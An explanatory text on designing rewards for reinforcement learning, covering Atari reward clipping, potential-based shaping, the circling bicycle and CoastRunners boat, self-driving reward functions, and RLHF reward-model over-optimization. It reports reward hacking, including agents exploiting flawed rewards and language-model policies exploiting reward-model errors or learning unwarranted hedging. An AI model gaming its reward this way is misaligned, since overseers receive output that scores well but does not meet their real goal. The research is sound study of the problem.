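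Mnih and colleagues dealt with the games' different scoring scales by changing the rewards during training. They replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, and left zeros alone. Other papers describe this as clipping rewards to the range from −1 to 1, which is equivalent when scores change by whole points. Clipping limited the size of the errors, so the researchers could use one learning rate for all the games. They still used the original points to measure how well the trained program played. They also warned that clipping could hurt performance, because the program could no longer tell large rewards from small ones.

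This changes the goal in Ms. Pac-Man, for example. The player moves through a maze eating pellets and, at certain times, can eat the ghosts that chase her. According to van Hasselt and colleagues, a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost between 100 and 1,600.

| Event | Points in the game | Reward after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| One pellet | 25 | 1 |
| Two pellets | 50 | 2 |
| One ghost, at most | 1,600 | 1 |

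The most valuable ghost in the game is worth 64 pellets, but after clipping it is worth only one pellet. Suppose the program is at a junction with two pellets on the left, one step apart, and that ghost on the right. In game points, left is worth 25 + 0.99 × 25 = 49.75 and right is worth 1,600. In clipped rewards, left is worth 1.99 and right is worth 1, so a program with perfect predictions would turn left and give up about 1,550 points.

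Clipping makes the program maximize how often it scores instead of how much. These goals are the same in Pong, where every reward is already between −1 and 1, but they differ in Ms. Pac-Man. More training will not correct this, because every temporal-difference error is calculated from the clipped reward. In Samuel's terms, Mnih and colleagues solved a problem with the coefficients that estimate progress by changing the ones that define the goal.

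Ms. Pac-Man ranked sixth from the bottom of the 49 games when the 2015 network's scores were compared with the human tester's. That alone doesn't show that clipping was the cause, because the weak games may have been hard for other reasons. Montezuma's Revenge, which ranked last, is Mnih and colleagues' example of a game that demands longer-term planning. A fairer test is to train the same program with and without clipping.

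### Rescaling the predictions instead

Van Hasselt and colleagues ran that test with a method called Pop-Art, which leaves the rewards unchanged and rescales the targets the network learns to predict. Pop-Art keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the targets. It subtracts the mean from each target and divides the result by the standard deviation, so the network always learns to predict numbers of moderate size. To convert a prediction back into points, the software multiplies the network's output by the standard deviation and adds the mean.

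The difficulty is that the mean and standard deviation keep changing. Suppose they are 20 and 10, and for some screen the network outputs 0.5, which stands for 0.5 × 10 + 20 = 25 points. The program then eats its first ghost, and the mean jumps to 40 and the standard deviation to 50. The same output of 0.5 would now stand for 65 points, although nothing about that screen has changed. Pop-Art prevents this by adjusting the last layer at the same moment:

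new weight = old weight × old deviation / new deviation

new bias = (old deviation × old bias + old mean − new mean) / new deviation

The bias is a constant that the last layer adds to its weighted sum. After this adjustment, the output for that screen becomes −0.3, which still converts to 25 points (−0.3 × 50 + 40). The name Pop-Art stands for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets".

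Because Pop-Art shifts all the targets by one amount and divides them by one number, a 1,600-point ghost still counts as much as 64 pellets. For 95% of the Atari games, the typical gradient size fell roughly between 1 and 20 with Pop-Art, whereas with clipping it still varied by a factor of almost 10,000.

The trained program learned to hunt ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man and scored higher than the clipped version, which had shown no preference for ghosts over pellets. Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games. The median improvement was only 0.4%, but large gains in a few games raised the average to 34%.

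Scores fell in some games, such as Time Pilot. The Pop-Art program learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which advances the game to the next level and brings many points at once. The program trained with clipped rewards ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, and this safer strategy scored more over a whole game. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute the result partly to the discount of 0.99, which makes rewards more than about a dozen seconds away count for little. Without clipping, the program learned from the game's real points, but it still maximized points over the next few seconds instead of the final score.

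Later comparisons also found that agents trained on clipped rewards often do well on the original scores. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained a single network to play all 57 games, which is harder because games with large scores can dominate the shared connection weights. With Pop-Art normalization, the network's median score was 110% of human performance with clipped rewards and 101% with unclipped ones. Without Pop-Art, it was about 60% with clipping and close to zero without. Normalization therefore mattered far more than clipping in that experiment. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) likewise found a significantly higher mean score with clipping than with several other ways of handling reward sizes. It explains that counting rewards regardless of their size suits the design of many Atari games.

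Clipping may work less well on other tasks. If each of the warehouse robot's rewards were clipped as it arrived, a parcel would add 1 point, a collision would subtract 1, and a minute would still subtract 1. A single parcel would then make up for a collision. The reckless and careful runs tied at 40 without clipping, but with it the reckless run would win, scoring 12 − 30 − 1 = −19 against 7 − 30 = −23.

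### Compressing large numbers without losing them

A network can also handle large rewards by predicting a compressed version of the return. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that Pohlen and colleagues introduced such a method in 2018 and found it significantly better than Pop-Art on Atari. It became the dominant way to train on unclipped Atari rewards and was used in Agent57, the leading Atari program at the time.

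DreamerV3, a system that learns many kinds of task with one group of settings, uses compression too. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, first described it, and the journal *Nature* published it in 2025. It trains a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next and what reward will follow, and then trains an actor and a critic on runs that the world model imagines. Its compression function is

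symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

The function maps 25 to 3.26, 1,600 to 7.38 and −1,600 to −7.38, and leaves numbers close to zero almost unchanged. An inverse function, symexp, turns 7.38 back into 1,600, the ghost's full value, which clipping would have lost.

Compression can still distort the goal when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a move has an even chance of earning 1,600 points for a ghost or nothing, so it is worth 800 points on average. A network trained to predict the compressed return by minimizing squared error would predict the average of 7.38 and 0, which is 3.69. That converts back to only 39 points, so two certain pellets worth 50 would look better.

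Hafner and colleagues therefore use a different output for rewards and returns. The critic assigns probabilities to fixed values, called bins, which lie close together near zero and increasingly far apart further out, up to about 485 million in each direction. Its prediction is the average of the bins, weighted by their probabilities. If the bins sit at symexp of each whole number, the two nearest to 1,600 are 1,096 and 2,980. Training then aims for a probability of 73% on the lower and 27% on the upper, which average to 1,600. For the uncertain move, the probabilities become 50% on zero, 37% on 1,096 and 13% on 2,980, and the average is the correct 800.

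This also solves the problem that led to clipping. The update depends on the gap between the predicted and intended probability of each bin. That gap can't exceed 1, whether the bin stands for 2 points or 2 million, so a large reward moves probability to a distant bin without making the update larger.

The actor needs a separate adjustment because it learns by Williams's rule, where larger rewards produce larger steps. Its objective also includes a small bonus for randomness, with a fixed coefficient of 0.0003, and large rewards would outweigh that bonus. DreamerV3 therefore divides the advantage by the spread of recent returns, measured from the 5th to the 95th percentile so that a few extreme returns don't determine it. It does this only when the spread is greater than 1. When rewards are rare, the returns may differ by little more than noise, and dividing by a tiny spread would amplify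 that noise.

Using the same settings for every task, DreamerV3 outperformed specialized methods on more than 150 tasks, including the 57 Atari games, robot control and three-dimensional mazes. In the building game Minecraft, every copy the researchers trained learned to find diamonds from sparse rewards and without human examples, which no earlier program had done. Researchers still often refer to the system, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists its symlog-based targets among the choices that stabilize its training.

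The handling of reward sizes explains only part of that performance. Hafner and colleagues removed techniques one at a time on 14 tasks and found that every technique helped on average. Part of the world model's training objective helped most, followed by the scaling of returns and the bins. Each technique was critical for some tasks and made little difference to others. In another test, they stopped either the reward and value predictions or the reconstruction of the system's inputs, such as screen images, from shaping what the world model learned. Removing the influence of reconstruction did far more damage, so predicting what the program will see shapes the connection weights in that part of DreamerV3 more than predicting how many points it will get.

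## A bicycle, a boat and a car: points for progress

DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds from rare, or sparse, rewards, but many learners fail at such tasks. Suppose a robot must make ten correct choices in a row, each from four options, and earns a point only after the tenth. If it chooses at random, it will succeed about once in a million attempts (4¹⁰ = 1,048,576). Until its first success, every reward is zero, so neither REINFORCE nor Q-learning can distinguish good choices from bad ones.

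Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, measured the effect in a small grid world called DoorKey-8×8, where an agent must find a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. They trained agents with PPO for 3,000 episodes. When the only reward was for reaching the goal, the agents succeeded in 2.3% of the last 100 episodes, averaged over ten training runs. With hand-made bonuses for progress, they succeeded in 100%.

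Adding bonuses of this kind is called reward shaping. The learner maximises the sum of the bonuses and the original reward, even though the bonuses are meant only as hints. If it can get a higher total by collecting bonuses and never reaching the goal, training will push it to do that.

### Riding in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, borrowed the idea of shaping from animal training. Their simulated bicycle had to stay upright and ride to a target. According to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024), the target was 1,000 metres from the start, and one neural network kept the balance while another steered. Randløv and Alstrøm used Sarsa, a training method closely related to Q-learning that updates its estimates using the action the program actually takes next instead of the action it currently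 rates best.

In the first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the bicycle for driving towards the target and did not punish it for driving away. The bicycle learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. They explained that the reward function had rewarded this behaviour, as quoted in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016).

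Suppose the bicycle starts 1 kilometre from the target and earns 1 point for every 10 metres it gets closer, with no penalty for moving away. Riding straight there earns 100 points and ends the run. If the bicycle instead rides in a circle with a radius of 30 metres, it gets about 60 metres closer on one half of each lap, which earns 6 points, and moves the same distance away on the other half. After 17 laps, or about 3.2 kilometres, it has 102 points and is back where it started.

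### Bonuses that cancel around a loop

Klassen's slides, from a seminar at the University of Toronto, present a 1999 paper of the same name by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they proved that a designer can add progress bonuses without changing which policy is best, provided that the bonuses have a particular form. The designer first gives every state, meaning every situation the learner can be in, a number called its potential, written Φ. States that seem closer to success get higher potentials. The bonus for moving from one state to the next is then

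bonus = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where γ is the discount. With γ = 1, meaning no discounting, the bonus is simply the change in potential.

Imagine a bicycle that can ride round four points, A, B, C and D. C is closest to the target, B and D are further away, and A is furthest. The designer sets Φ to 0 at A, 3 at B, 6 at C and 3 at D.

| Step | Bonus for progress only | Change in potential |
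|---|---|---|
| A to B | +3 | 3 − 0 = +3 |
| B to C | +3 | 6 − 3 = +3 |
| C to D | 0 | 3 − 6 = −3 |
| D to A | 0 | 0 − 3 = −3 |
| Whole lap | +6 | 0 |

Klassen's example also subtracts 1 point per step and gives 100 for reaching the goal. With progress-only bonuses, a lap earns 6 − 4 = 2 points, so the learner always scores higher by riding another lap before heading for the goal. If the bonuses are changes in potential instead, a lap loses 4 points, the same as with no bonuses.

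The same cancellation happens with any choice of potentials. Each state's potential enters the sum twice, once with a plus sign when the bicycle arrives and once with a minus sign when it leaves. With γ = 1, the total bonus is therefore zero on a closed loop and Φ(last state) − Φ(first state) on any other run, whichever way the bicycle went in between.

The formula must include the discount because otherwise the early gains in a lap would outweigh the later losses. With γ = 0.9, plain changes in potential around the same loop would be worth 3 + 2.7 − 2.43 − 2.19 = 1.08 at the start of the lap, so circling would again earn a net reward. The correct formula gives bonuses of 2.7, 2.4, −3.3 and −3, which add up to 2.7 + 2.16 − 2.67 − 2.19 = 0 after discounting.

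When γ = 1, the theorem also requires the end state to have a potential of 0. If the bicycle falls over at C and the software simply stops the run there, the bicycle keeps the 6 points it collected on the way, so it is rewarded for falling close to the target. If the fall instead takes it to an end state with Φ = 0, the last bonus is 0 − 6 = −6, which cancels those points.

The proof that the best policy survives takes only a few lines. Write Q(s, a) for the action value of action a in state s, as in Q-learning. For the original task, it satisfies

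Q(s, a) = average of [reward + γ × best Q(s′, a′)]

where s′ is the next state, a′ is the action taken there, and the average is over the possible next states. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. On the right, also add γΦ(s′) outside the last term and subtract Φ(s′) inside it, which changes nothing overall:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = average of [reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ × best (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This equation has the same form as the first, with the bonus added to the reward and Q − Φ in place of Q. The action values of the shaped task are therefore the old ones minus Φ(s). If turning left was worth 8 and turning right 5 in a state with a potential of 6, they are now worth 2 and −1. Left is still better by 3 points because the potential depends only on the state, so it lowers the value of every action there by the same amount. As Klassen notes, the same identity holds for every policy, so a nearly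 best policy in the shaped task is also nearly best in the original.

Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that no other kind of added bonus is guaranteed to keep a worse policy from scoring highest, unless the designer knows more about the task. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number is harmless, as it was for the warehouse robot.

The bonuses can change how fast the program learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these bonuses makes the same updates as one without them that starts with the potentials added to its initial predictions. A good potential is therefore a good first guess at the value of each state. If the guess were perfect, every state in the shaped task would have a value of 0, and the learner could find the right action by looking one step ahead. In one of the 1999 experiments, an agent crossing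 a grid lost 1 point per step, and each move went in the intended direction about 80% of the time. The potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, so a square 8 steps away had a potential of −10.

REINFORCE benefits less from these bonuses. If the training procedure credits each action with all the rewards that follow it, the bonuses after that action add up to −Φ(s), so the potential acts as a baseline. This can reduce noise, but on average it doesn't move the policy towards a goal that it has never reached. Methods that bootstrap from predictions benefit sooner because they can use the change in potential after a single step.

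### The boat that didn't finish

Under the theorem, the best policy for the original reward remains the best, whatever that reward is. OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), most people understand the goal as finishing the race quickly and preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing and included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games.

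The program found an isolated lagoon where the boat could turn in a large circle and keep knocking over the same three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It still scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than it could have by completing the course normally.

The boat's circling looks like the bicycle's, and DeepMind (2020) explains it the same way. In that account, the real objective was to finish quickly, and the points for targets were a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not based on a potential. If so, a designer with a separate reward for finishing could have fixed the boat's behavior by replacing the target points with changes in potential along the course.

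OpenAI's description fits a different diagnosis, because the target points were the whole reward. There was no separate reward for finishing that a potential could have preserved. Suppose the researchers had kept those points and added potential-based bonuses for progress around the course. Each lap of the lagoon would have begun and ended at the same place, so its bonuses would have cancelled out, and the boat would still have earned full points for the three targets. The proof above guarantees that if circling the lagoon was the better choice without the bonuses, it would have remained so with them. The designers had to change the base reward to get the boat to finish.

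OpenAI suggested three ways to avoid this kind of failure. A program could learn from demonstrations, since the vast majority of people would try to finish the course. People could judge its attempts, and OpenAI thought a very small amount of this feedback might have prevented the circling. Or the program could train on many racing games and infer what they usually reward. OpenAI warned that a program trained this third way could carry a wrong assumption into a new setting, for example that driving off the road matters little because the penalty for it was small in every earlier game.

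Engineers often call this kind of result reward hacking, and now also use the term for language models that score well in ways their designers didn't intend. Knox, Allievi and colleagues object in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) that the term implicitly blames the learner for correctly optimising a flawed reward.

### Reading a car's coefficients

The boat's designers discovered the flaw by watching the trained program. Knox and colleagues looked for such flaws before any training, by calculating the reward that a function would give to trips that are easy to rank. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied ten of them in detail, usually writing to the researchers for information missing from the papers. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount, time step and conditions for ending a run.

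The first comparison was between a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and a car that stays parked. Nearly everyone would rather leave a car parked than send it into a certain crash, so the parked car should score higher. Nine of the ten papers gave enough information to calculate both scores, and in seven of those nine, the crash scored higher.

Under a hypothetical reward function, a car earns 100 points per kilometre and loses 100 for a collision. Its destination is 5 kilometres away. If it crashes halfway, it scores 250 − 100 = 150, while a car that stays parked scores 0. The penalty equals the reward for one kilometre, though the designer may have thought it was heavy. This crash would outscore staying parked at any penalty below 250 points.

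The other two reward functions ranked the crash below the parked car, so Knox and colleagues applied a finer test. They added a third trip, in which the car arrives safely, and asked how likely success must be before setting out scores as well as staying parked:

score when parked = p × score for arriving + (1 − p) × score for crashing

If the hypothetical collision penalty rises to 1,000 points, arriving is worth 500 and crashing halfway is worth 250 − 1,000 = −750. The expected score is zero at p = 0.6, because 0.6 × 500 − 0.4 × 750 = 0, so the car should set out if it expects to crash on fewer than 40% of its trips. Knox and colleagues converted this probability into kilometres per collision. At p = 0.6 there are 1.5 safe trips for every crash, so the car drives 7.5 kilometres on safe trips plus 2.5 before the crash, or 10 kilometres per collision. A shortcut gives the same answer in this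 simple case, because 10 kilometres earn 1,000 points and one collision cancels them.

Knox and colleagues then compared the published reward functions with estimates for American drivers, including one for 16- and 17-year-olds who are legally drunk. Even the strictest of the nine functions would score driving above staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers. One of the nine came from work on a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge by real-world standards. The drunk-driving figure is approximate, but an error of a few times in either direction would hardly matter against a gap of 2,000 times.

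These reward functions came from research papers, and the results don't show how often the trained cars crashed. A policy can be safer than its reward requires, for instance because a car that crashes stops earning points. The test concerns whether further training would favour speed or safety when the two conflict.

A realistic collision penalty is awkward to use. If the hypothetical designer would tolerate one collision per 500,000 kilometres, the penalty has to be 50 million points, and the clipping used for Atari would reduce it to 1. A beginner that crashes constantly would also learn, correctly, that it should not move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a good policy, or with a small penalty that rises to its true value as the driving improves. The second method is a temporary form of shaping, and the final reward still reflects the intended trade-off.

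They found shaping in at least 13 of the 19 publications. Some designers rewarded cars for overtaking or staying near the middle of the lane, and others penalised changing lanes. These habits often go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. They looked closely at eight of the papers with shaping, and none separated the bonuses from the true reward or discussed whether the bonuses preserved the best policy. One did report that its cars failed to take the best line round a track, partly because the reward kept them in the centre.

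Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues that they had chosen their coefficients by writing down a weighted sum, training a car, watching it drive and adjusting the sum until they were satisfied. This probably explains why the review found no failure as blatant as the boat's, since a designer would notice a car driving in circles and change a coefficient. It would be harder to notice that the sum made one crash every 10 kilometres acceptable, particularly if training stopped before the car had learned to exploit this. Coefficients tuned this way may also suit only the algorithm and length of training that the designer used.

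More recent work on driving suggests that a long sum can also be harder to optimise. *CaRL* (2025) reports that PPO failed with a popular sum of shaped driving rewards when each update averaged over more data, which normally makes training more reliable. The paper's alternative reward has one main term, the share of the route that the car completes. Breaking a rule either ends the episode or multiplies that term by a factor below one. In the CARLA driving simulator, a policy trained with this reward on 300 million samples reached a driving score of 64 on a benchmark of long routes, far above the scores of reinforcement learning methods with more complex rewards.

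A fixed penalty of 100 points subtracts the same amount whether the car has earned 50 points or 5,000, whereas multiplying by 0.5 always removes half of the points it applies to. Knox's first test is still worth running on a reward that uses multiplication. If a crash only ends the episode, a car that crashes halfway along the route keeps its points for that half and scores higher than a parked car, which has none.

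### When a language model writes the reward

According to figures cited in *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026), 92% of practitioners still tune rewards by hand, and 89% report rewards that fall short of what they wanted. Several research groups now have a language model write the reward function as a short program, based on a description of the task.

Wang and colleagues tried this on their grid worlds, mainly with Claude Haiku 4.5. In one of its programs for DoorKey-8×8, the language model repeated the mistake of 1998 by giving the agent 0.02 points for every step forward. Fifty steps earned a full point, and reaching the goal would have stopped the agent from earning more. The agent walked in circles, collected a high total and reached the goal only about 5% of the time.

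Other generated programs worked, so the results varied greatly between training runs. On average, agents trained with a reward that the model wrote in one attempt succeeded 58.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues then let the model revise its program up to three times. After each short trial of 500 episodes, software compared the total reward with the success rate. If the reward was high but success was below 20%, the software warned the model that the agent might be collecting bonuses without finishing. Average success rose to 97.6%.

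The warnings may have helped less than those two figures suggest, because the prompt for the revised programs also listed common mistakes in reward design. Success was 87.6% when the model got that list and the raw results but no specific diagnosis, and 68.6% when it got the raw results alone. Wang and colleagues also ran a stricter test with three language models and two tasks, in which the first attempt had the same list and a full description of the software. After they corrected for multiple comparisons, none of the six comparisons showed a statistically reliable benefit from revision.

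Shaping also made some tasks harder. In a grid with a strip of lava to avoid, agents succeeded 64.4% of the time with no bonuses, 38.2% with the model's first set of bonuses and 54.4% after revision. In another grid, with four rooms, the unshaped reward beat every alternative, including the one people designed. Software can check success exactly in these small worlds, and the automatic warning depends on that check.

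Sadikoglu and colleagues worked on goals that are harder to check. When a four-legged robot trots, the legs in each diagonal pair should move together. But if the reward is mostly for moving forward, the robot may pull itself along with its front legs, drag the back ones, and still score well. Their method, ROOT, shows videos of each trained robot to a model that can interpret video. Language models then use the video model's comments to choose which earlier reward program to revise and how.

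For trotting, ROOT scored 86.8% on a combined measure of staying upright, speed, leg coordination and smoothness, calculated from the simulator. The best of five other methods scored 79.6%. On a sideways crab walk, however, ROOT scored 47.7%, while another method, Text2Reward, scored 65.2%. People preferred ROOT's results in 51% to 63% of paired comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference.

The video scores need particular caution. One competing method scored only 9.8% on the simulator's measure of trotting, yet a video model rated its robot 4.61 out of 5 for matching the request, close to ROOT's 4.67. The two measures can disagree because a robot can look right and still score badly in the simulator, for example by trotting at the wrong speed. But a designer who used the video score as the reward would have had almost no reason to prefer one of these robots to the other.

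## InstructGPT: a reward learned from human comparisons

A program can count parcels, and a simulator can measure how fast a robot trots, but nobody has written a formula that separates helpful answers from unhelpful ones. People can usually say which of two answers they prefer, though, and a second neural network can learn to predict their choices. This network, called a reward model, outputs a single number for each answer, and training uses that number as the reward.

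*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games, and estimated that 5,000 human judgments took about five hours of work. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used the method to train a language model to summarize Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, extended it to requests of almost any kind. They started from GPT-3, a model trained to continue text from the internet, and called the result InstructGPT.

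### From rankings to scores

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to a sample of prompts. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on these answers by supervised learning. Contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of many prompts. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36.

The reward model was a language model with 6 billion connection weights and a new last layer that produced one number. Its scores became predictions about people through the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

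probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73. The same logistic function gave the warehouse robot its 65% chance of taking the fast route.

Each comparison adjusts the gap between the two scores in proportion to the prediction's error. If the predicted chance of choosing A is 0.73, a choice of A widens the gap in proportion to 1 − 0.73 = 0.27, and a choice of B narrows it in proportion to 0.73. When 73 people in 100 choose A, these adjustments cancel (73 × 0.27 = 27 × 0.73), so the gap settles where the predicted share matches the actual one. Backpropagation turns the adjustments into changes to the reward model's connection weights, as in other supervised learning.

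The formula uses only the difference between scores, so 102 and 101 also give 73%. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and a score of 2 by itself doesn't show that an answer is good. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all the scores so that the contractors' own written answers averaged 0. The size of the gap does matter, since scores of 4 and 2 would give 88%.

Contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. In a separate test, reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors whose rankings they had been trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other contractors.

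### Three terms in one objective

The researchers then froze the reward model and trained the language model with PPO to increase a weighted sum:

objective = reward-model score − 0.02 × log(new probability / starting probability) + 27.8 × log-probability of ordinary text

The first two terms are averages over the answers the model writes during training. The third is an average over text from GPT-3's original training data.

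The reward-model score pulls the model towards answers that contractors would probably prefer. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a model trained on that score alone can end up giving only a narrow set of high-scoring answers that exploit the reward model's errors.

The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. It is 0.02 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the model now gives an answer and the probability it gave before reinforcement learning. The average of this log ratio is called the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. An answer that has become 1,000 times more probable has a log ratio of 6.9 and loses 0.14 points. The penalty keeps the model's answers near the kind of text the reward model was trained on, but it is fairly weak. One extra point of score offsets a log ratio of 50, which in a 100-token answer means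 that each token has become about 1.65 times more probable on average.

Suppose an answer scores 1.5 and has a log ratio of 10. The penalty is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, so the reward is 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3. If the critic predicted 0.9 for that prompt, the advantage is +0.4, and the update makes the answer's tokens more probable. The contractors' rankings affect this step only through the score of 1.5.

The third term, which mixes ordinary text into the training, helps the model keep its other abilities. Without it, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Adding the term reduced these declines on all the tests, though the model still trailed GPT-3 on some of them. Ouyang and colleagues tried raising the drift penalty instead, but this cut the reward significantly and never fully restored performance on the two tests they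 used for tuning.

This third term is supervised learning on existing text, not a reward for anything the model did. Training adds its gradient to the PPO gradient just before updating the weights. The coefficients are exchange rates, like the warehouse robot's reward weights, so a coefficient of 27.8 doesn't make this term more important than the drift penalty.

### What the contractors preferred

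To test the result, contractors judged answers to prompts from customers whose data the researchers had kept out of training. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time (±3 points), though both had 175 billion connection weights. When GPT-3's prompt included worked examples to help it follow instructions, they preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time (±4 points). They also preferred an InstructGPT model with only 1.3 billion weights to the full-size GPT-3.

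Many of these prompts came from people using earlier InstructGPT models, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results were similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. Contractors who had supplied no training data also preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This is evidence that the model hadn't merely learned the quirks of 40 people, but it is weaker evidence that the wider public would agree, because both groups of contractors came from the same hiring companies.

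The model also learned habits that the contractors probably didn't intend to teach. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say, then listed some possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this came partly from their instructions, which told contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims. The reward model may have learned to give hedged answers higher scores whether or not the hedging was warranted.

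### When the score rises and the answers get worse

Measuring how answer quality changes over a whole training run would take a huge number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people and treated this "gold" model's scores as the truth. They used 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, to imitate it. They then optimized a language model against one of the smaller models and tracked the scores from both that model and the gold model.

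The smaller model's score went on rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. This is called over-optimization. Gao and colleagues described it in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

gold score with best-of-n = d × (α − β × d)

gold score with reinforcement learning = d × (α − β × log d)

In best-of-n, the model writes n answers and software keeps the one with the highest score, so no connection weights change. The constants α and β come from fitting the curves and differ between the two methods. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the best-of-n curve would peak at a gold score of 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Halving β would double both the distance and the height of the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000 and found that it still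 fit.

Over-optimization was less severe with larger reward models. As their size increased, β fell smoothly and the peak gold score rose. With reinforcement learning, α hardly changed. Making the language model larger had much less effect on over-optimization. A language model with 6 billion weights gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but both reached their peak gold score at almost the same distance.

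Random errors in the smaller reward model can't easily explain the fall. Suppose its score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer that scores 2 points above average should then be about 1 point above average in gold score, and one that scores 4 points above should be about 2 points above. Half of the apparent gain is false, but more optimization still raises the gold score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may give high scores to answers that are far too long.

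*Chasing the Tail* (2025) also finds the problem among the highest-scoring answers. It calculates the effect of reversing a reward's ranking either at the top or at the bottom. With errors at the top, results could look acceptable while the policy stayed close to its starting point, but they collapsed as it moved away. A reward model that is accurate on average can therefore still be a poor target for training, because training pushes the policy toward the answers the model rates highest.

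Gao and colleagues found a result that complicates the usual case for the drift penalty. In their experiments, the penalty made training settle at a shorter distance but did not measurably improve the gold score at any given distance, so its effect was like stopping training early. They warned that this might depend on their settings, and they did not compare penalties using human judges.

### How far the data allow

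*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that learn from comparisons without training a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted those results, but a quadratic in d fitted them about as well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the decline. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes.

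Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes can help, because the reward model is then trained on the kinds of answers the policy now produces. In simulations with a gold model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimization shrank with each round of retraining. The improvement began to level off after three rounds, and some over-optimization always remained.

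Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave better results but had no clean formula for how much better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit for a simplified model in which the true scores of possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread of the true scores, K is the KL divergence the designer allows, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data contain no information about the rest. The gain grows slowly because the expected best of N draws from a bell curve grows only with the square root of log N. Once K exceeds the logarithm, raising it further can't raise this limit and risks over-optimization. Doubling the data justifies raising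 K by only about 0.7.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gold score depends on M, the number of comparisons, using a gold model with 70 billion weights and up to 300,000 comparisons. The score followed the square root of log M closely, even when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises that square root from 2.53 to 3.55. If the law continued to hold, an equal further improvement would need about 1.2 billion comparisons. For the smallest reward models, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. The experiments selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, so the law still needs to be tested with real human preferences and with policy training.

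Richer feedback may help more than a larger amount of the same kind. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) compared a reward model that learned only an expert model's numerical scores with one that also learned the expert's written comments. Policies over-optimized the scores-only model within 200 training steps in every round, while the model that also learned comments was significantly more robust.

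### Checklists as rewards

A reward model may score one answer 2 and another 1 without giving reasons. Some developers now write a checklist, or rubric, for each prompt and have a language model grade each item. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on medical and scientific questions. A language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria per question, usually from a reference answer. In one version, the reward was the weighted share of criteria the answer met, with weights of 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall.

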